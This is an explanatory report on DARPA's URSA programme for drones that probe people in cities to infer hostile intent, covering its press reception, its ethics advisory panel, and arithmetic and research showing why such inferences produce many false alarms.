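# Reactions to DARPA's URSA programme and to machines that judge hostile intent

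## What URSA proposed and how the press first described it

Urban Reconnaissance through Supervised Autonomy (URSA) was a research programme of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds early-stage technology for the US military. DARPA announced it in May 2018 and planned about three years of work. Drones, ground robots and fixed sensors would go into a city ahead of a foot patrol, approach people and record how they responded. This would give soldiers some evidence about who was a fighter and who was a civilian before they met anyone. The programme drew little press coverage, most of it in trade magazines.

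### Why watching was not enough

*URSA*, DARPA's official programme page, begins by explaining that attackers can move and approach unseen in cities, where troops also have to protect civilians. The military usually sends soldiers out on foot to look for threats, which takes many people and a lot of time and exposes the soldiers to attack.

Armies already watch cities with cameras and drones, but according to GCN (2018), a trade magazine on government technology, existing systems could not reliably find snipers or hidden fighters. Even in plain view, a fighter may look and move like a passer-by. In Nextgov/FCW's interview *Can battlefield drones spot threats to troops?*, Army Lt. Col. Philip Root, then acting deputy director of the DARPA office behind URSA, gave the example of a van approaching a traffic checkpoint at 55 miles per hour. The soldiers have 15 seconds to work out whether it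 is full of explosives or full of children, and it looks the same from the outside either way.

In Root's example, soldiers put out a stop sign. They learn a little if a driver speeds past it, though the driver of a van full of children might do the same. They then send up a flare, or fire warning shots if their orders allow it, and learn more from each response. At some point, Root said, the driver has failed a number of tests. He called the stop sign a probe, meaning a stimulus used deliberately to learn from the response. URSA would probe people on foot with spoken warnings, sounds and laser dots.

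The probes were supposed to reveal hostile intent. In US rules of engagement, the orders that govern when troops may use force, the term means the threat of imminent use of force. DARPA used it more loosely, alongside "combatants", "hostile forces" and "threats", as if these words all described the same people, which they need not. A fighter walking home may threaten nobody at that moment, while a frightened shopkeeper with a pistol might, even though he would ordinarily count as a noncombatant, a person who is not taking part in the fighting. Root also wavered in how he used the term. He said that anyone who stayed after every chance to leave "would then have hostile intent", and moments later that a person who stayed outdoors might have a very good reason and not be hostile at all.

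### DARPA's scenario

DARPA offered one worked example, and the early reports mostly copied it. *Surveillance that spots suspicious behavior*, a GCN report that also appears on Route Fifty, gives the full text:

1. A fixed sensor near an overseas military base detects someone crossing an intersection towards the base, away from the normal pedestrian routes.
2. A drone with a loudspeaker delivers a warning message. The person runs into a neighbouring building.
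3. Someone comes out of a different door at the far end of the building. The system confirms that it is the same person and sends a second drone.
4. The second drone establishes that the person is again moving towards a restricted area. It releases a non-lethal flash-bang, a device that makes a bright flash and a loud noise, at a safe distance. This is to make sure of the person's attention for a second, sterner warning.
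5. A third drone flies directly in front of the person and shines an eye-safe laser dot on them. Video from the second drone shows no change in gait or direction.
6. The system alerts the human supervisor, with a summary of the observations, the warnings, the responses and the person's current location.

The first human on the American side appears at step 6 of DARPA's example. By then three drones have confronted someone who has walked, run and gone on walking, and one of them has set off a flash-bang. DARPA wrote the example with the machines as the actors throughout, and it leaves open whether a soldier approved each launch or the flash-bang. Root said in Nextgov/FCW that "at no point is the autonomy doing this on its own", which is hard to reconcile with the example unless it omits some human approval.

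On the programme page, DARPA stated that humans would make the final decision on whether to escalate or reduce the response to a perceived threat. In the scenario, however, the machines escalate from a spoken message to a flash-bang before anyone gets the alert. DARPA's statement fits the scenario best if "final" refers to whatever the soldiers do after reading the summary. On that reading, humans decide whether to use real force, and the machines decide on the earlier measures, including the flash-bang.

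The phrase "supervised autonomy" in the programme's name is loose enough to allow this. It means that machines carry out tasks themselves while a person oversees them and keeps the main decisions, but the designers settle which decisions count as the main ones. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. URSA as DARPA described it would select people for attention, and the flash-bang is the closest thing in it to a weapon, but the sequence ends in a report rather than an attack.

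DARPA did plan armed drones for cities that year. In its February 2018 budget request, *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2018), it sought $15 million for the coming year for an effort called Persistent Deterrence in Urban Environments. Ground and air robots would openly watch areas that troops had already cleared, so that the military could hold those areas without soldiers present. The plan included air vehicles with "lethal and non-lethal capabilities" and a step-by-step escalation of force, by analogy with police patrols. The entry is poor evidence of what URSA was for. Some of it sounds much like URSA, but it does not mention the programme, and no known document connects the two.

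### Dates, money and contractors

DARPA briefed possible bidders on URSA before it presented the programme to the public. It announced the briefing in a notice, *Urban Reconnaissance Through Supervised Autonomy (URSA)* (2018). Registration ended on 25 April 2018, and the briefing was closed to the media and the general public. The financial and political blog Zero Hedge dated the public unveiling to 10 May.

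The plan had two phases over 36 months, with up to $22 million for the first. DARPA wanted bidders to spend the money on algorithms for telling threats from noncombatants, and to keep costs down by using existing hardware rather than developing new sensors or aircraft. According to the list of aims in Route Fifty, the software had to build up evidence over time and from several sources, and deliver results quickly enough to help a soldier on foot. It also had to follow and re-identify people accurately enough for the military to act on the result, since step 3 of the scenario works only if the person at the second door is the same person. The list also included an "appropriate amount of human intervention", but did not specify how much.

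DARPA awarded the contracts in December 2018 and January 2019. Nextgov/FCW names four companies (Draper Laboratory, Scientific Systems Co., SRI International and Soar Technology) and puts the combined value at $22.6 million. Phase 1 was to last 18 months, with trials in simulation, in augmented reality and in the field. Each contractor would give a demonstration at the end, and Root expected about two to go on to Phase 2.

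Only one team advanced to Phase II. Kitware, a computer vision company, announced that DARPA had chosen the team led by Soar Technology (SoarTech), with Kitware, Michigan Tech Research Institute and Threat Tec as subcontractors. Phase II would involve much more field testing than Phase I, from 2020 through the spring of 2022. Kitware's job was to detect people in video from fixed cameras, drones and ground robots, recognise them when they reappeared and identify what they were doing.

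Kitware also counts three teams in Phase I, while the interview gives four contractors. Two companies may have joined forces, or one may have left early, but neither source explains the difference. There is also no public explanation of why DARPA kept one team when Root had expected two, and it would be a mistake to treat that choice as evidence for or against the technology.

### The Phase 1 test goal

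An early article on URSA, Michael Peck's *The Pentagon Has a Plan to Use Robots to Patrol Cities* in The National Interest, reported that the first-phase test would use a patch of urban terrain about the size of a football field. It would hold twenty enemy combatants and twenty civilians, and the target was to identify twelve of the combatants.

Twelve in twenty is a 60% detection rate. Peck gave no limit on the false alarm rate, the share of harmless people whom a system wrongly flags as threats. Without such a limit the goal means little, because a system that flagged all forty people would meet it. DARPA had promised full details in a formal solicitation on the federal contracting website, but a search did not locate that document. Peck's article is the only source found for the goal, so the twelve-in-twenty figure is unconfirmed, and it is unclear whether DARPA set a false alarm limit.

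### What the first reports added and dropped

The same search finds six separate pieces of journalism, none from a national newspaper or broadcaster. Five report on the new programme: GCN's, Peck's, Zero Hedge's, one in the aerospace magazine Aviation Week, and one on the security trade site iHLS that largely repeats GCN. The sixth is the April 2019 interview with Root by Lauren C. Williams of FCW, a magazine for government technology managers. It ran under several titles, including Defense Systems' *Can AI and autonomous systems detect hostile intent?* (2019) and Route Fifty's *Can autonomous systems detect hostile intent?* (2019), so it can look like several reports. A few blogs reposted DARPA's notice or other people's articles.

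GCN's account was the most neutral and read much like a notice of available work, covering the problem, the full scenario, what DARPA wanted and the funding. The article explained that URSA would go beyond existing surveillance by provoking responses and measuring them, but the headline, "Surveillance that spots suspicious behavior", left that out. It also changed "hostile" to "suspicious", a far lower bar, since many harmless people behave suspiciously when a drone is following them. iHLS's *Autonomous Technologies that Indicate Hostile Intent Required* kept "hostile intent" but left out the supervisor. Graham Warwick's *Darpa's URSA*, for Aviation Week, stayed closest to the agency's own framing with the subtitle "Distinguishing Combatants From Civilians".

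DARPA had proposed to gather information before troops arrived, but Peck's headline described robots patrolling the cities and did not indicate that the cities were overseas. In his opening, he wrote that the network would automatically determine which inhabitants were hostile, and that ground troops could then be called in to "finish them off". DARPA's scenario has no such step and ends with a supervisor receiving a summary. The National Interest printed the whole scenario below Peck's opening, including the words "non-lethal" and "human supervisor", so readers who continued could see where the opening was wrong.

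Peck was also the only outside writer in this group to question whether URSA would work. DARPA had admitted that the programme needed significant advances in sensing, understanding behaviour and autonomous decision-making. Peck thought this was probably an understatement and added that such a system "would seem vulnerable to false alarms and spoofing". Spoofing here means deliberately giving the system false signs. For example, a fighter who knows how URSA works could stop when the loudspeaker tells him to, go indoors like everyone else and wait. Peck raised both objections in a single sentence and did not argue for either, but they are the right ones to pursue.

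Zero Hedge quoted DARPA's stated objective, then said that, "in other words", the Pentagon was developing cameras on drones and other robots to monitor cities and separate "civilians and terrorists". DARPA had written "combatants". The change matters because "combatant" implies a war, whereas people look for terrorists in peacetime and at home, and the paraphrase did not mention that URSA was for soldiers on patrol. It also left out the warnings and the responses, which made URSA sound like mass camera surveillance. Like The National Interest, Zero Hedge then gave the scenario, including the flash-bang and the supervisor.

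None of these headlines mentions a human decision or a non-lethal device. The articles mention both, mainly because the writers quoted DARPA's example. Neither GCN nor Peck reported DARPA's assurance that humans would make the final decision, but the programme page is undated, and DARPA could have added that line after they wrote.

By the time Williams interviewed Root, DARPA had made ethics part of how it presented the programme. The online introduction in Nextgov/FCW calls URSA "notorious" for building in legal, moral and ethical concerns, while the print edition, Williams (2019), says only that it seeks to do so. Root told her about a panel of lawyers, ethicists, philosophers and academics (the LME panel, for legal, moral and ethical) that had begun work before the contracts went out. He also said that there was little data on how people react to drones that approach them, that someone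 having a bad day might throw a rock at one, and that innocent suspects are often the angry ones. In 2019 he said that he was not convinced URSA would work and that it might end up "terrorizing the population", a stronger warning than anyone outside the programme had given in the early coverage. Intelligence Community News' *DARPA seeks NEED proposals* reports that DARPA later sought probes that would not raise tensions, under a project called NEED.

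## The case for URSA as supervised, non-lethal reconnaissance

Nearly everyone who defended URSA in public had worked on it or advised it. That is a reason to partly discount their accounts of how well the programme went, but a reader can judge their arguments without trusting them.

### More time to decide

Root's argument starts from how little time soldiers have at a checkpoint. The van in his example is travelling at 55 miles per hour and covers about 370 metres in the 15 seconds they have. In that time they must give all their signals and decide whether to shoot. If they decide wrongly, they may be killed or may kill a family. With one more minute's notice, they could start signalling when the van was about 1.5 kilometres further away.

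A foot patrol may have no approach road to watch, and a soldier and a civilian can surprise each other at a corner. In Defense One's *Here’s the Key Innovation in DARPA AI Project*, Root said DARPA wanted to "replicate a traffic control point, but do so in the wild". The soldier would then have a "folder of information" about the person before they met, as Root put it in Nextgov/FCW.

The problem he described is real. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) cites a study of more than 2,000 incidents that attributed half of all civilian harm incidents in Afghanistan to misidentification. Rebecca Crootof, a law professor who later worked at DARPA, was writing about targeting in general, so the figure does not show how often foot patrols make this mistake.

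Root disliked seeing URSA as a way to find targets and preferred to see it as a way to help noncombatants get out of the way. A drone might announce that US forces were coming and suggest that people go into the nearest building. On this view, URSA does some good whenever someone hears the warning and goes indoors. Root told Defense One that future wars would take place in large cities, where the population "can't just go to the mountains", and that troops would be operating among people who did not want to be there.

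Root's most attractive argument supports URSA's warnings, the part that least needed a research programme. A warning can help anyone who hears it, whatever the software concludes about them, and a drone with a loudspeaker could deliver it. Only judging whether people are hostile needs new science. That depends on correctly reading the behaviour of those who stay outside, and DARPA wanted its contractors to spend their money on it.

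On the harder part, he argued that soldiers and civilians are already in danger, so the military cannot shirk the problem. He asked whether the system would be right and answered, "Absolutely not, but it'll be better than the nothing we have now." Despite his doubts about URSA, he was convinced that someone should try it and pass on the lessons.

That does not follow automatically, because wrong information can be worse than none. A soldier who might hesitate over an unknown man in the street may not hesitate if the soldier's folder shows that the man ignored three warnings. But the man may be deaf, a possibility Root raised. He suggested trying another kind of signal, such as a laser on the ground, to confirm that the person had noticed. Whether URSA is better than "nothing" depends on how often such checks catch the mistake.

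Root also said that DARPA would use autonomy where suspicion was low and involve people more closely as suspicion rose. This approach is more cautious than DARPA's published scenario, and he may have been describing a later design.

### Advisers before engineers

Root also defended how DARPA was building the system. The LME panel started work before the contracts were issued, met every quarter and gave written technical guidance. Root's comments suggested why engineers might need that guidance. He said that harm comes in degrees and that warning shots can do more harm than a message, but that nobody had turned that spectrum into something usable, and the contractors "just want a number".

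The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a nonprofit that does research for the Pentagon, ran the work. None of the public accounts quotes the guidance or lists all the panel's members. They also don't say when the panel first met, so it is unclear whether the advisers had any say in the scenario that DARPA published in May 2018. Just Security's author page for Mitt Regan, a Georgetown law professor, lists him as a member of IDA's advisory group to DARPA on AI ethics but doesn't name URSA.

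Defense One put "Ethics From the Start" in its headline and called the early use of advisers the truly innovative part of URSA. Root told the magazine that DARPA might previously have considered ethical questions at the end of a programme. He said he did not know whether the technology would work, but he knew that it would be "far more ethical". That was a strong claim to make in March 2019, when the contractors had been at work for only a few months and field trials were still to come.

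The magazine's other source was Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. He praised DARPA for consulting a range of experts early enough for their concerns to affect the design. The article disclosed that he was one of the experts advising URSA. He was surprised that DARPA had tried early consultation on URSA, because he thought supervised autonomy raised few difficult ethical problems. He was concerned about how the system presented information to people, and was more comfortable with machines that report facts than with machines that make judgments.

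Two IDA researchers, Daniels and Williams (2020), made the fullest argument for the method in *Day Zero Ethics for Military AI*, an essay for the national security site War on the Rocks. They wrote that URSA "is not a weapons system". That is correct but incomplete, because the system's reports would reach people with weapons. Daniels and Williams also assume in their own advice that the law of war has to shape the design.

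Daniels and Williams wanted legal and ethical review "early and often", beginning long before Milestone A, an early formal decision point in the Pentagon's acquisition process. Their best example is based on international humanitarian law, which requires armed forces to distinguish combatants from civilians and to treat a person of unknown status as a civilian. A system that is unsure about someone would therefore have to check with a human operator before doing anything that might cause that person disproportionate harm. Because the check takes time, engineers have to decide at the outset which decisions the machine will make, how long the operator needs to review them, and how much delay the mission can allow. If they leave this until late, they may have built a system that cannot wait for the operator.

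The essay also proposed a separate written record of ethical risks, like the one developers already keep for technical risks. It would set out in plain language what the system depends on, where it could fail and what research is missing. Developers would walk through a mission in detail and mark each point where control passes between machine and human; for DARPA's scenario, they would have to show who approves the use of the flash-bang.

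DARPA funded this research, according to a note under the essay. Brian Williams led the effort that he and Owen Daniels recommended as a model. They admitted that early review would cost money and might need extra staff, but argued that it would avert ethical problems that might otherwise prevent deployment. That argument may persuade officials, but it presents ethics review partly as a way to get systems into use, which is what critics of such review suspect.

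### What the advice changed

There is some evidence that the panel altered the design. Arthur Holland Michel's *Inside the messy ethics of making war with machines* (MIT Technology Review, 2023) reports that, after URSA's advisory group gave its input, the software would label people only as persons of interest, never as threats. The hope was that this would make soldiers less likely to jump to the wrong conclusion, and Williams said there was also a legal reason. The change narrowed DARPA's original aim. It also meant that "suspicious", which had looked like a careless substitute for "hostile" in GCN's headline, came close to describing what the software would flag.

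Crootof gave further examples in *Front- and Back-End Accountability for Military AI* in 2024. She was then DARPA's first visiting scholar for ethical, legal and societal implications (ELSI), the agency's later name for this kind of review, but wrote in a personal capacity. She reported that URSA's working group had asked for a more explainable and transparent system, with a more intuitive interface that was less likely to bias its user. The designers welcomed much of this as good engineering. Their changes gave the operator more information and more options, which Crootof said made it possible to reduce the risk of certain accidents.

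Crootof described her time in such a working group that July in Frazier, Crootof and Patja's *Rebecca Crootof on AI, DARPA, and the ELSI Framework* (2024), a podcast from the legal site Lawfare. The group worked on a DARPA programme that she did not name. Without telling the group, DARPA had planned to compare development with and without its recommendations. The contractors tended to want the recommendations and did not want to build a version without them, so DARPA dropped the comparison. Crootof later learned that the contractor who had adopted the most recommendations was the only one to meet every goal and go on to the next phase. In answer to the worry that ethics review slows research, she added that the programme had kept to its timetable.

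The programme was very probably URSA:

- Her article describes URSA's contractors reacting to the advice in almost the same words.
- Her faculty page, University of Richmond School of Law's *Rebecca Crootof*, shows that she was a legal and ethical consultant from 2018 to 2024 to the IDA division where Daniels and Williams worked.
- URSA took only one team into its second phase.
- DARPA's *Integrating ELSI* (2024), an episode of the agency's own podcast, presented URSA as one of three examples of building this review into a programme.

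None of these sources mentions the planned comparison, so the identification is still an inference. If it is right, the SoarTech team was the successful contractor and the others missed some of their goals, which would have given DARPA a simple reason to keep one team when Root had expected about two.

Even so, the advice may not have caused the success. The contractors chose how much of it to take, so a strong team might have taken more because it was quicker to see the value of a clearer interface, or because it was ahead of schedule and had more time to build one. Either would have produced the same result even if the advice had no effect. There were also only three teams in the first phase, by Kitware's count, so the single winner had a one in three chance of being the team that took the most advice by coincidence. The losing teams seem to have taken some of the advice too, so nobody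 knows how a team would have done without it.

If DARPA had assigned the teams to the two tracks itself, self-selection would not have been a problem, but the number of teams would still have been small. The remaining evidence is that the contractors, who were competing for more money, chose to spend effort on these recommendations. This suggests that they found the recommendations useful, but they may also have wanted to please DARPA, which had set up the panel.

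### Who sets the terms

A contractor's approval is an odd measure of ethical advice. If the engineers would have welcomed every recommendation anyway, the panel never had to press for a change that made the system less effective or harder to sell. The ban on labelling people as threats comes closest to an exception.

Critics of military research object more broadly that ethics review makes a project look legitimate while the military and its contractors still set the terms. The most pointed version of this objection is about a later DARPA programme, ASIMOV (Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values), which aims to measure how ethically difficult a military situation is and how ready an autonomous weapon is to handle it. DARPA had paid Raytheon, now part of the arms company RTX, to work out the ethics of weapons that Raytheon would make. In an article in The New Republic,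 a philosopher from a team that had applied unsuccessfully compared this to a headline in The Onion, a satirical newspaper. The reporter asked Peter Asaro, a philosopher and vice chair of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, whether he worried that contractors might decide the ethical terms for their own weapons, and he said they do so anyway.

Asaro, who had not applied, also doubted that anyone could measure ethics in this way. He said people develop moral character by making some bad decisions and learning from them, whereas a machine can only practise something billions of times. Jeremy Davis, a philosopher at the University of Georgia who had applied, was troubled that no one was paying attention to the data such systems treat as evidence. He feared that soldiers would say they had killed someone because the computer told them to. URSA's folder of information could give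 them the same excuse, though Davis was not discussing URSA.

The complaint about arms makers is partly right. DARPA (2024) lists seven ASIMOV contractors, including RTX's research centre, Lockheed Martin, Saab and Kitware, which had also worked on URSA. Another is the University of New South Wales, and ASU News' *ASU researchers awarded DARPA contract to develop framework for measuring ethical readiness* (2025) reports that academics at Arizona State University share that university's contract. DARPA stressed that ASIMOV builds no weapons, has an ELSI advisory group and will make its work public. But the military is supplying the standard as well as the money, since DARPA defined "military operational values" as the principles that guide military personnel and made adherence to the commander's intent a key part of the programme.

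Only part of this applies to URSA. Its advisers were separate from the companies building the system, so no contractor was in charge of judging its own ethics. The point about the military does apply. By Crootof's own description, DARPA's programme managers choose the problem, set the measures of success, pick the contractors and decide which designs advance. Root described the panel's output as guidance, and nobody has reported that the panel could stop any of the work. Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024) make a related argument about academics in general. They studied Defense Department calls for research proposals from 2007 to 2023 and concluded that even calls for "basic" research enlist scientists in a war-fighting agenda. Their argument would also apply to advisers, who take part in a project even when they improve it.

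Crootof answered doubts about ASIMOV by saying that DARPA did not assume a computer could capture ethics, and that it would be useful to find out more definitely whether one could. She told Frazier and colleagues that it would be a failure if people considered ethics review done after one conversation and a worksheet. She wants accountability as well as review, through a system that would compensate all civilians harmed in war, because accidents will happen however careful the designers are.

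URSA's defenders can also use Asaro's remark. If contractors will set the terms anyway, an adviser who gets them to drop the word "threat" has done more for people in the street than one who stayed away. This is a good argument for joining the panel, but it does little to support treating the panel's existence as a reason to trust the system, which is roughly what Root did in 2019. Crootof wrote that review "might scuttle a program", but gave no example of a program that review had stopped.

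### DARPA's ethics work after URSA

By 2024, DARPA was trying to extend the approach to the whole agency, which starts about 50 programmes a year according to its *Introducing ELSI* (2024). Its director, Stefanie Tompkins, called 2024 the "Year of ELSI". Crootof set up a standard assessment for programmes still being planned, in which an adviser and the programme's staff would discuss who might use the technology, whom it might harm and what could go wrong. In DefenseScoop's *DARPA moves to mitigate possible unintended consequences of AI* (2024), Tompkins said she also wanted programmes to inform policymakers, who otherwise tended either to accept a technology or to ban it.

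DARPA meant the work to continue. It advertised for a successor to start in December 2024 or January 2025 (DARPA, *Visiting Scholar*), and Crootof told Frazier in July 2024 that interviews were under way. A search found no named scholar for 2025 or 2026, and no notice that DARPA had ended the post or the assessments. Stephen Winchell became DARPA's new director on 20 May 2025 (DARPA, 2025).

Crootof wrote in April 2026 that under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth the Pentagon had scrapped its policies for reducing civilian harm, closed the institutions set up to carry them out and eliminated the posts, for which it had earlier hired about 166 people. Her article does not mention DARPA's ethics reviews, and it is not publicly known whether they survive.

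## Whether a machine can infer hostile intent from behaviour

Brian Williams told Holland Michel that DARPA originally wanted URSA to work out people's intentions by itself, but dropped that feature at its advisers' urging. But software that picks out some people on a street and not others still has to infer danger from behaviour, and a soldier who reads its report will probably do the same.

The fullest list of the difficulties came from Root, who was defending the programme.

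### When a response is evidence

Ignoring a warning is evidence of hostile intent only if hostile people ignore warnings more often than harmless people do. If 80% of fighters and 20% of civilians ignore a particular warning, the odds that someone is a fighter become four times higher when that person ignores it. If half of each group ignores it, the odds don't change, no matter how sharp the video is.

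Harmless people might fail such a test because they are deaf, as Root acknowledged, or because the street is too noisy. Anger is an even less reliable sign of hostile intent. Root told Nextgov/FCW that innocent suspects are often the angry ones. If so, anger should lower suspicion, and software that treated it as a threat would be systematically wrong. Root also doubted that there was any way to react to a drone buzzing in one's face "other than with anger". If everyone reacted that way, soldiers could not use anger to distinguish hostile people from harmless ones.

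DARPA's scenario is similarly ambiguous. After the first warning, the person runs into a neighbouring building. DARPA did not give the wording of that warning, but Root's sample message advised people to go to the nearest building. The person may be escaping, taking cover or following the advice in the warning.

Root said that anyone left outside "would then have hostile intent". That is true only if every civilian leaves, and he had just conceded that "they can't all just leave". He rightly added that people may have good reasons to stay out, so staying outside is weak evidence of hostile intent at best. Paul Scharre, who advised URSA, told Defense One in 2019 that machines were not very good at deciding whether a person was a combatant.

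### How rare fighters are

Even a good sign of hostile intent can mislead when few people are fighters. The figures below are illustrative, not URSA data. They start from the Phase 1 goal that Peck reported, which was to detect 60% of twenty fighters among twenty civilians, and assume a false alarm rate of 10%. The system would flag 12 fighters and 2 civilians, so 12 of its 14 flags (86%) would be right.

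If the same twenty fighters were in a district of 10,000 people, the same software would still flag 12 of them, but it would also flag 10% of the 9,980 civilians, or 998 people. Only 12 of the 1,010 flags, about 1.2%, would be right, because the base rate, the share of people who are fighters, would have fallen from one in two to one in 500. For even half of the flags to be right, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 10% to about 0.12%. A very good result in a trial with equal numbers of fighters and civilians could therefore be a poor guide to how the system would perform in a city.

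### Whether repeated warnings solve the problem

URSA's defenders can reasonably reply that the system was meant to accumulate evidence over several responses before judging anyone, as soldiers do when the driver of Root's van fails one test after another.

The arithmetic supports him up to a point. Suppose, as before, that 80% of fighters and 20% of civilians in the district of 10,000 ignore each warning. If the responses are independent, about 10 of the 20 fighters ignore all three warnings (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51%), and so do about 80 of the 9,980 civilians (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8%). Fighters are still a minority of those who ignore all three, but they make up 11% of that group, compared with one in 500 of the whole district, and more warnings would raise their share further.

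Independence here means that civilians who ignore the first warning are no more likely than other civilians to ignore the second. A deaf person breaks that assumption, because deafness causes them to miss each warning. If 1% of civilians cannot perceive any of the warnings and the rest behave as before, about 100 more civilians ignore all three, and the share of fighters among the people who do so falls to about 5%.

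| Warnings ignored in a row | Share who are fighters if responses are independent | Share if 1% of civilians can perceive no warning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| 3 | 11% | 5% |
| 5 | 67% | 6% |
| 7 | 97% | 4% |

Additional warnings soon stop helping to identify fighters. Some fighters give in after each warning, but the hundred civilians who cannot perceive the warnings never do, so they eventually make up most of the people who remain. After seven warnings, software that assumed a person's responses to each warning were independent would put the chance that a remaining person was a fighter at 97%, when the correct figure was 4%.

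Changing the type of signal, as DARPA planned, would probably address only some of the reasons people fail to respond. Its scenario goes from a loudspeaker to a flash-bang to a laser dot, and a deaf person might well notice the last two. But a father on his way to fetch a child may notice all three and keep walking, and a frightened person may not understand any of them and may become more frightened with each one.

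The Sociable's *Pentagon wants autonomous surveillance vehicles that can distinguish friend from foe* describes a real case like this from the US military records that WikiLeaks published. In June 2005 a vehicle carrying 11 civilians approached a checkpoint at Hurricane Point in Iraq. The driver ignored hand and arm signals, then warning shots, and accelerated. The guards fired at the grille and then at the driver, killing seven people, two of them children. The account gives no reason for the driver's behaviour, but panic alone could explain all of it.

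DARPA later accepted part of this objection. In its call for the NEED project, which The Sociable quotes, the agency wrote that even an "audio hail" changes how local people behave and makes false positives more likely. The first probe in URSA's scenario was an audio hail, a warning from a loudspeaker.

The defenders' best remaining answer is that URSA would never test a whole district. Root said "we have to start with some suspicion", and DARPA's scenario begins with someone who has left the normal pedestrian routes and is heading for a base. Suppose this first screen picks out 80% of the fighters and 5% of the civilians. About 48% of the people who then ignore three warnings would be fighters, even if 1% of the civilians cannot perceive any of the warnings. A patrol could use that information, but it would be a poor basis for shooting anyone.

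It also depends on the people who stray being as able as anyone else to understand a warning. Someone who cannot read the signs, is confused, or is new to the area is more likely both to leave the normal route and to misunderstand a drone. If 5% of the civilians who stray cannot take in any warning, the share of fighters drops to about 22%. Whether URSA could work therefore depends on quantities that would have to be measured, and none of the public accounts of the programme include them.

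### Missing data and bias

People's reactions to drones would have been difficult to measure. Little data existed, and Root expected the social science to develop alongside the software. When his interviewer raised cultural differences, he agreed that DARPA had to consider them but did not say how. These differences could change the results considerably. People who have lived under armed drones may run from any drone, while people used to hobbyists' drones may ignore it, so data from one city may be wrong for another.

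Trials have their own weakness as a source of data, because the people in them are only playing fighters and know that nobody will shoot them. Someone told to act in a hostile way is likely to do what he imagines a hostile person does, and software trained on his performance would learn that stereotype. No public account describes the footage the contractors used to train their systems, so it is unclear how far they avoided this problem. Kitware, which worked on recognising activities, acknowledged that AI can fail in surprising ways because its data is biased.

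Daniels and Williams, URSA's own ethics reviewers, acknowledged in 2020 "a known lack of research" on how reliably AI recognises certain types of human behaviour, though they did not list the types. They added that developers often had to rely on anecdotal memories of combat to describe the places where a system would operate, and that in most cases data capturing the subtleties of those places did not exist. Inferring hostile intent from a behaviour requires knowing both how often it precedes an attack and how often it does not. Soldiers probably remember what a man did before an ambush better than they remember the hundreds of people who did the same thing and went home.

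Using the system would not automatically supply the missing evidence, because if a man ignores three warnings and then walks away, nobody finds out whether he was a fighter.

### What current AI can recognise

Machine perception has improved greatly since URSA's trials, and AI now infers ordinary intentions from everyday video about as well as people do. For *IntentQA*, the main test of this ability, Li, Wei and colleagues (2026) collected 4,303 videos of daily life and 16,297 questions about them. They chose examples in which the same action has different purposes in different settings. Pointing at a cup may mean "give me water" at a dinner table and "clean this" beside a sink of dirty dishes.

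*IntentVLM* (Rahimi, Grislain and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that proposes several goals that might explain what a person is doing, then selects the most likely one. The system reached up to 80% accuracy across that test and another, matching human performance. This is good evidence against the claim that machines cannot read intentions from video at all.

It is much weaker evidence that they could do URSA's job. Rahimi and colleagues assume that the person in the video is not being deceptive, which is reasonable for a robot helping in a kitchen but not for a system looking for fighters hiding among civilians. Li and colleagues kept only examples on which all three annotators agreed, which tended to exclude the unclear cases that a patrol most needs help with. Matching human performance would not be enough either. In Fallujah in March 2004, soldiers killed a man on a bicycle who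 would not slow down and found no explosives in his basket, according to records cited by The Sociable.

Performance also varies with who is in the picture and where they come from:

- Liu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *CultureVLM*, tested 16 models on material from 188 countries and regions. The models did better on Western concepts than on African and Asian ones, and such models often misread gestures.
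- *Mind the Gesture* (2025) compared gestures that are offensive in the United States with gestures that are offensive elsewhere. The image generator DALL-E 3 recognised 27–41% of the first group and 8–16% of the second. The study also found a tendency among models to flag harmless gestures as offensive.
- *VIGNETTE* (2025) asked three small open models who was in a picture and what they were doing. Accuracy was generally higher for socially dominant groups and low for Sikhs, even with a turban as a clue. The pattern was not simple, since the models did well on French and Russian people and badly on Germans and Greeks.

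These models are now fairly old, and newer ones may well do better. Liu and colleagues found that further training on their own data improved results, so at least some of the bias is fixable. But the tests mostly measure something easier than URSA's task. *Are Vision Language Models Cross-Cultural Theory of Mind Reasoners?* (2025) points out that existing cultural tests check whether a model recognises objects, places and practices, not whether it understands how culture affects what people think and mean.

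The definition of a threat can affect results as much as the model does. *What Helps Language-Model Agents Review Violent Video?*, a November 2026 study, used AI to label speech in clips mostly from films, web videos and news. The system marked 715 lines as threats when the definition included giving orders, but 129 when the researchers limited it to threats of violence. DARPA's loose use of "hostile intent" would have left its contractors with a similar choice about how broadly to define the term.

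In *Semantically-Aware ISR*, a call for proposals published in August 2026, DARPA described large vision-language models as weak when evidence is spread over space and time, such as when someone loiters near a site or a crowd disperses unusually fast. It also said they were fragile in unfamiliar conditions and where data on rare threats is scarce, and used too much power for small drones. DARPA has a reason to stress the limits of existing tools when asking for new research, but these are the conditions in which URSA would have operated.

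Better perception would help. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025), a white paper by the German defence company Hensoldt and the research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, describes a hypothetical but plausible case in which a system guarding a military camp detects a group of people from a distance but cannot tell whether they are playing, running or digging. An officer points a closer camera at them and sees that they are children playing. Good cameras and software might also detect that a man never turned his head towards the loudspeaker, which would reveal some of the shared causes that make repeated warnings less useful.

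Perception cannot distinguish hostile people from harmless ones if they behave the same way, though. If a fighter and a shopkeeper walk down the same street in the same way, even perfect video would not show which is the fighter. Enemies who spoof the system imitate harmless behaviour on purpose, so the evidence would be weakest against the most capable enemy.

### The "one small problem" criticism

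Critics of military research have a more general explanation for why such programmes go ahead anyway. For *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, a study of Defense Department calls for proposals, Widder and colleagues collected 7,187 documents and read a selection closely. They found a recurring pattern that they call the "one small problem" caveat, in which the department praises progress on a technique, concedes that the technique does not yet work in realistic conditions, and treats the shortfall as a reason to fund more research.

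The study does not mention URSA. Its nearest example is Mind's Eye, a DARPA programme from 2010 that sought a "smart camera" able to recognise actions, such as a vehicle approaching a checkpoint, and predict what would happen next. In one illustration, a boy carrying a box walks towards a soldier, and the system should predict that he will hand it over. Widder and colleagues remark that in a present-day conflict the soldier might shoot him instead. In 2022 DARPA again asked for software to analyse activities and "patterns of life", this time with a human analyst working alongside it.

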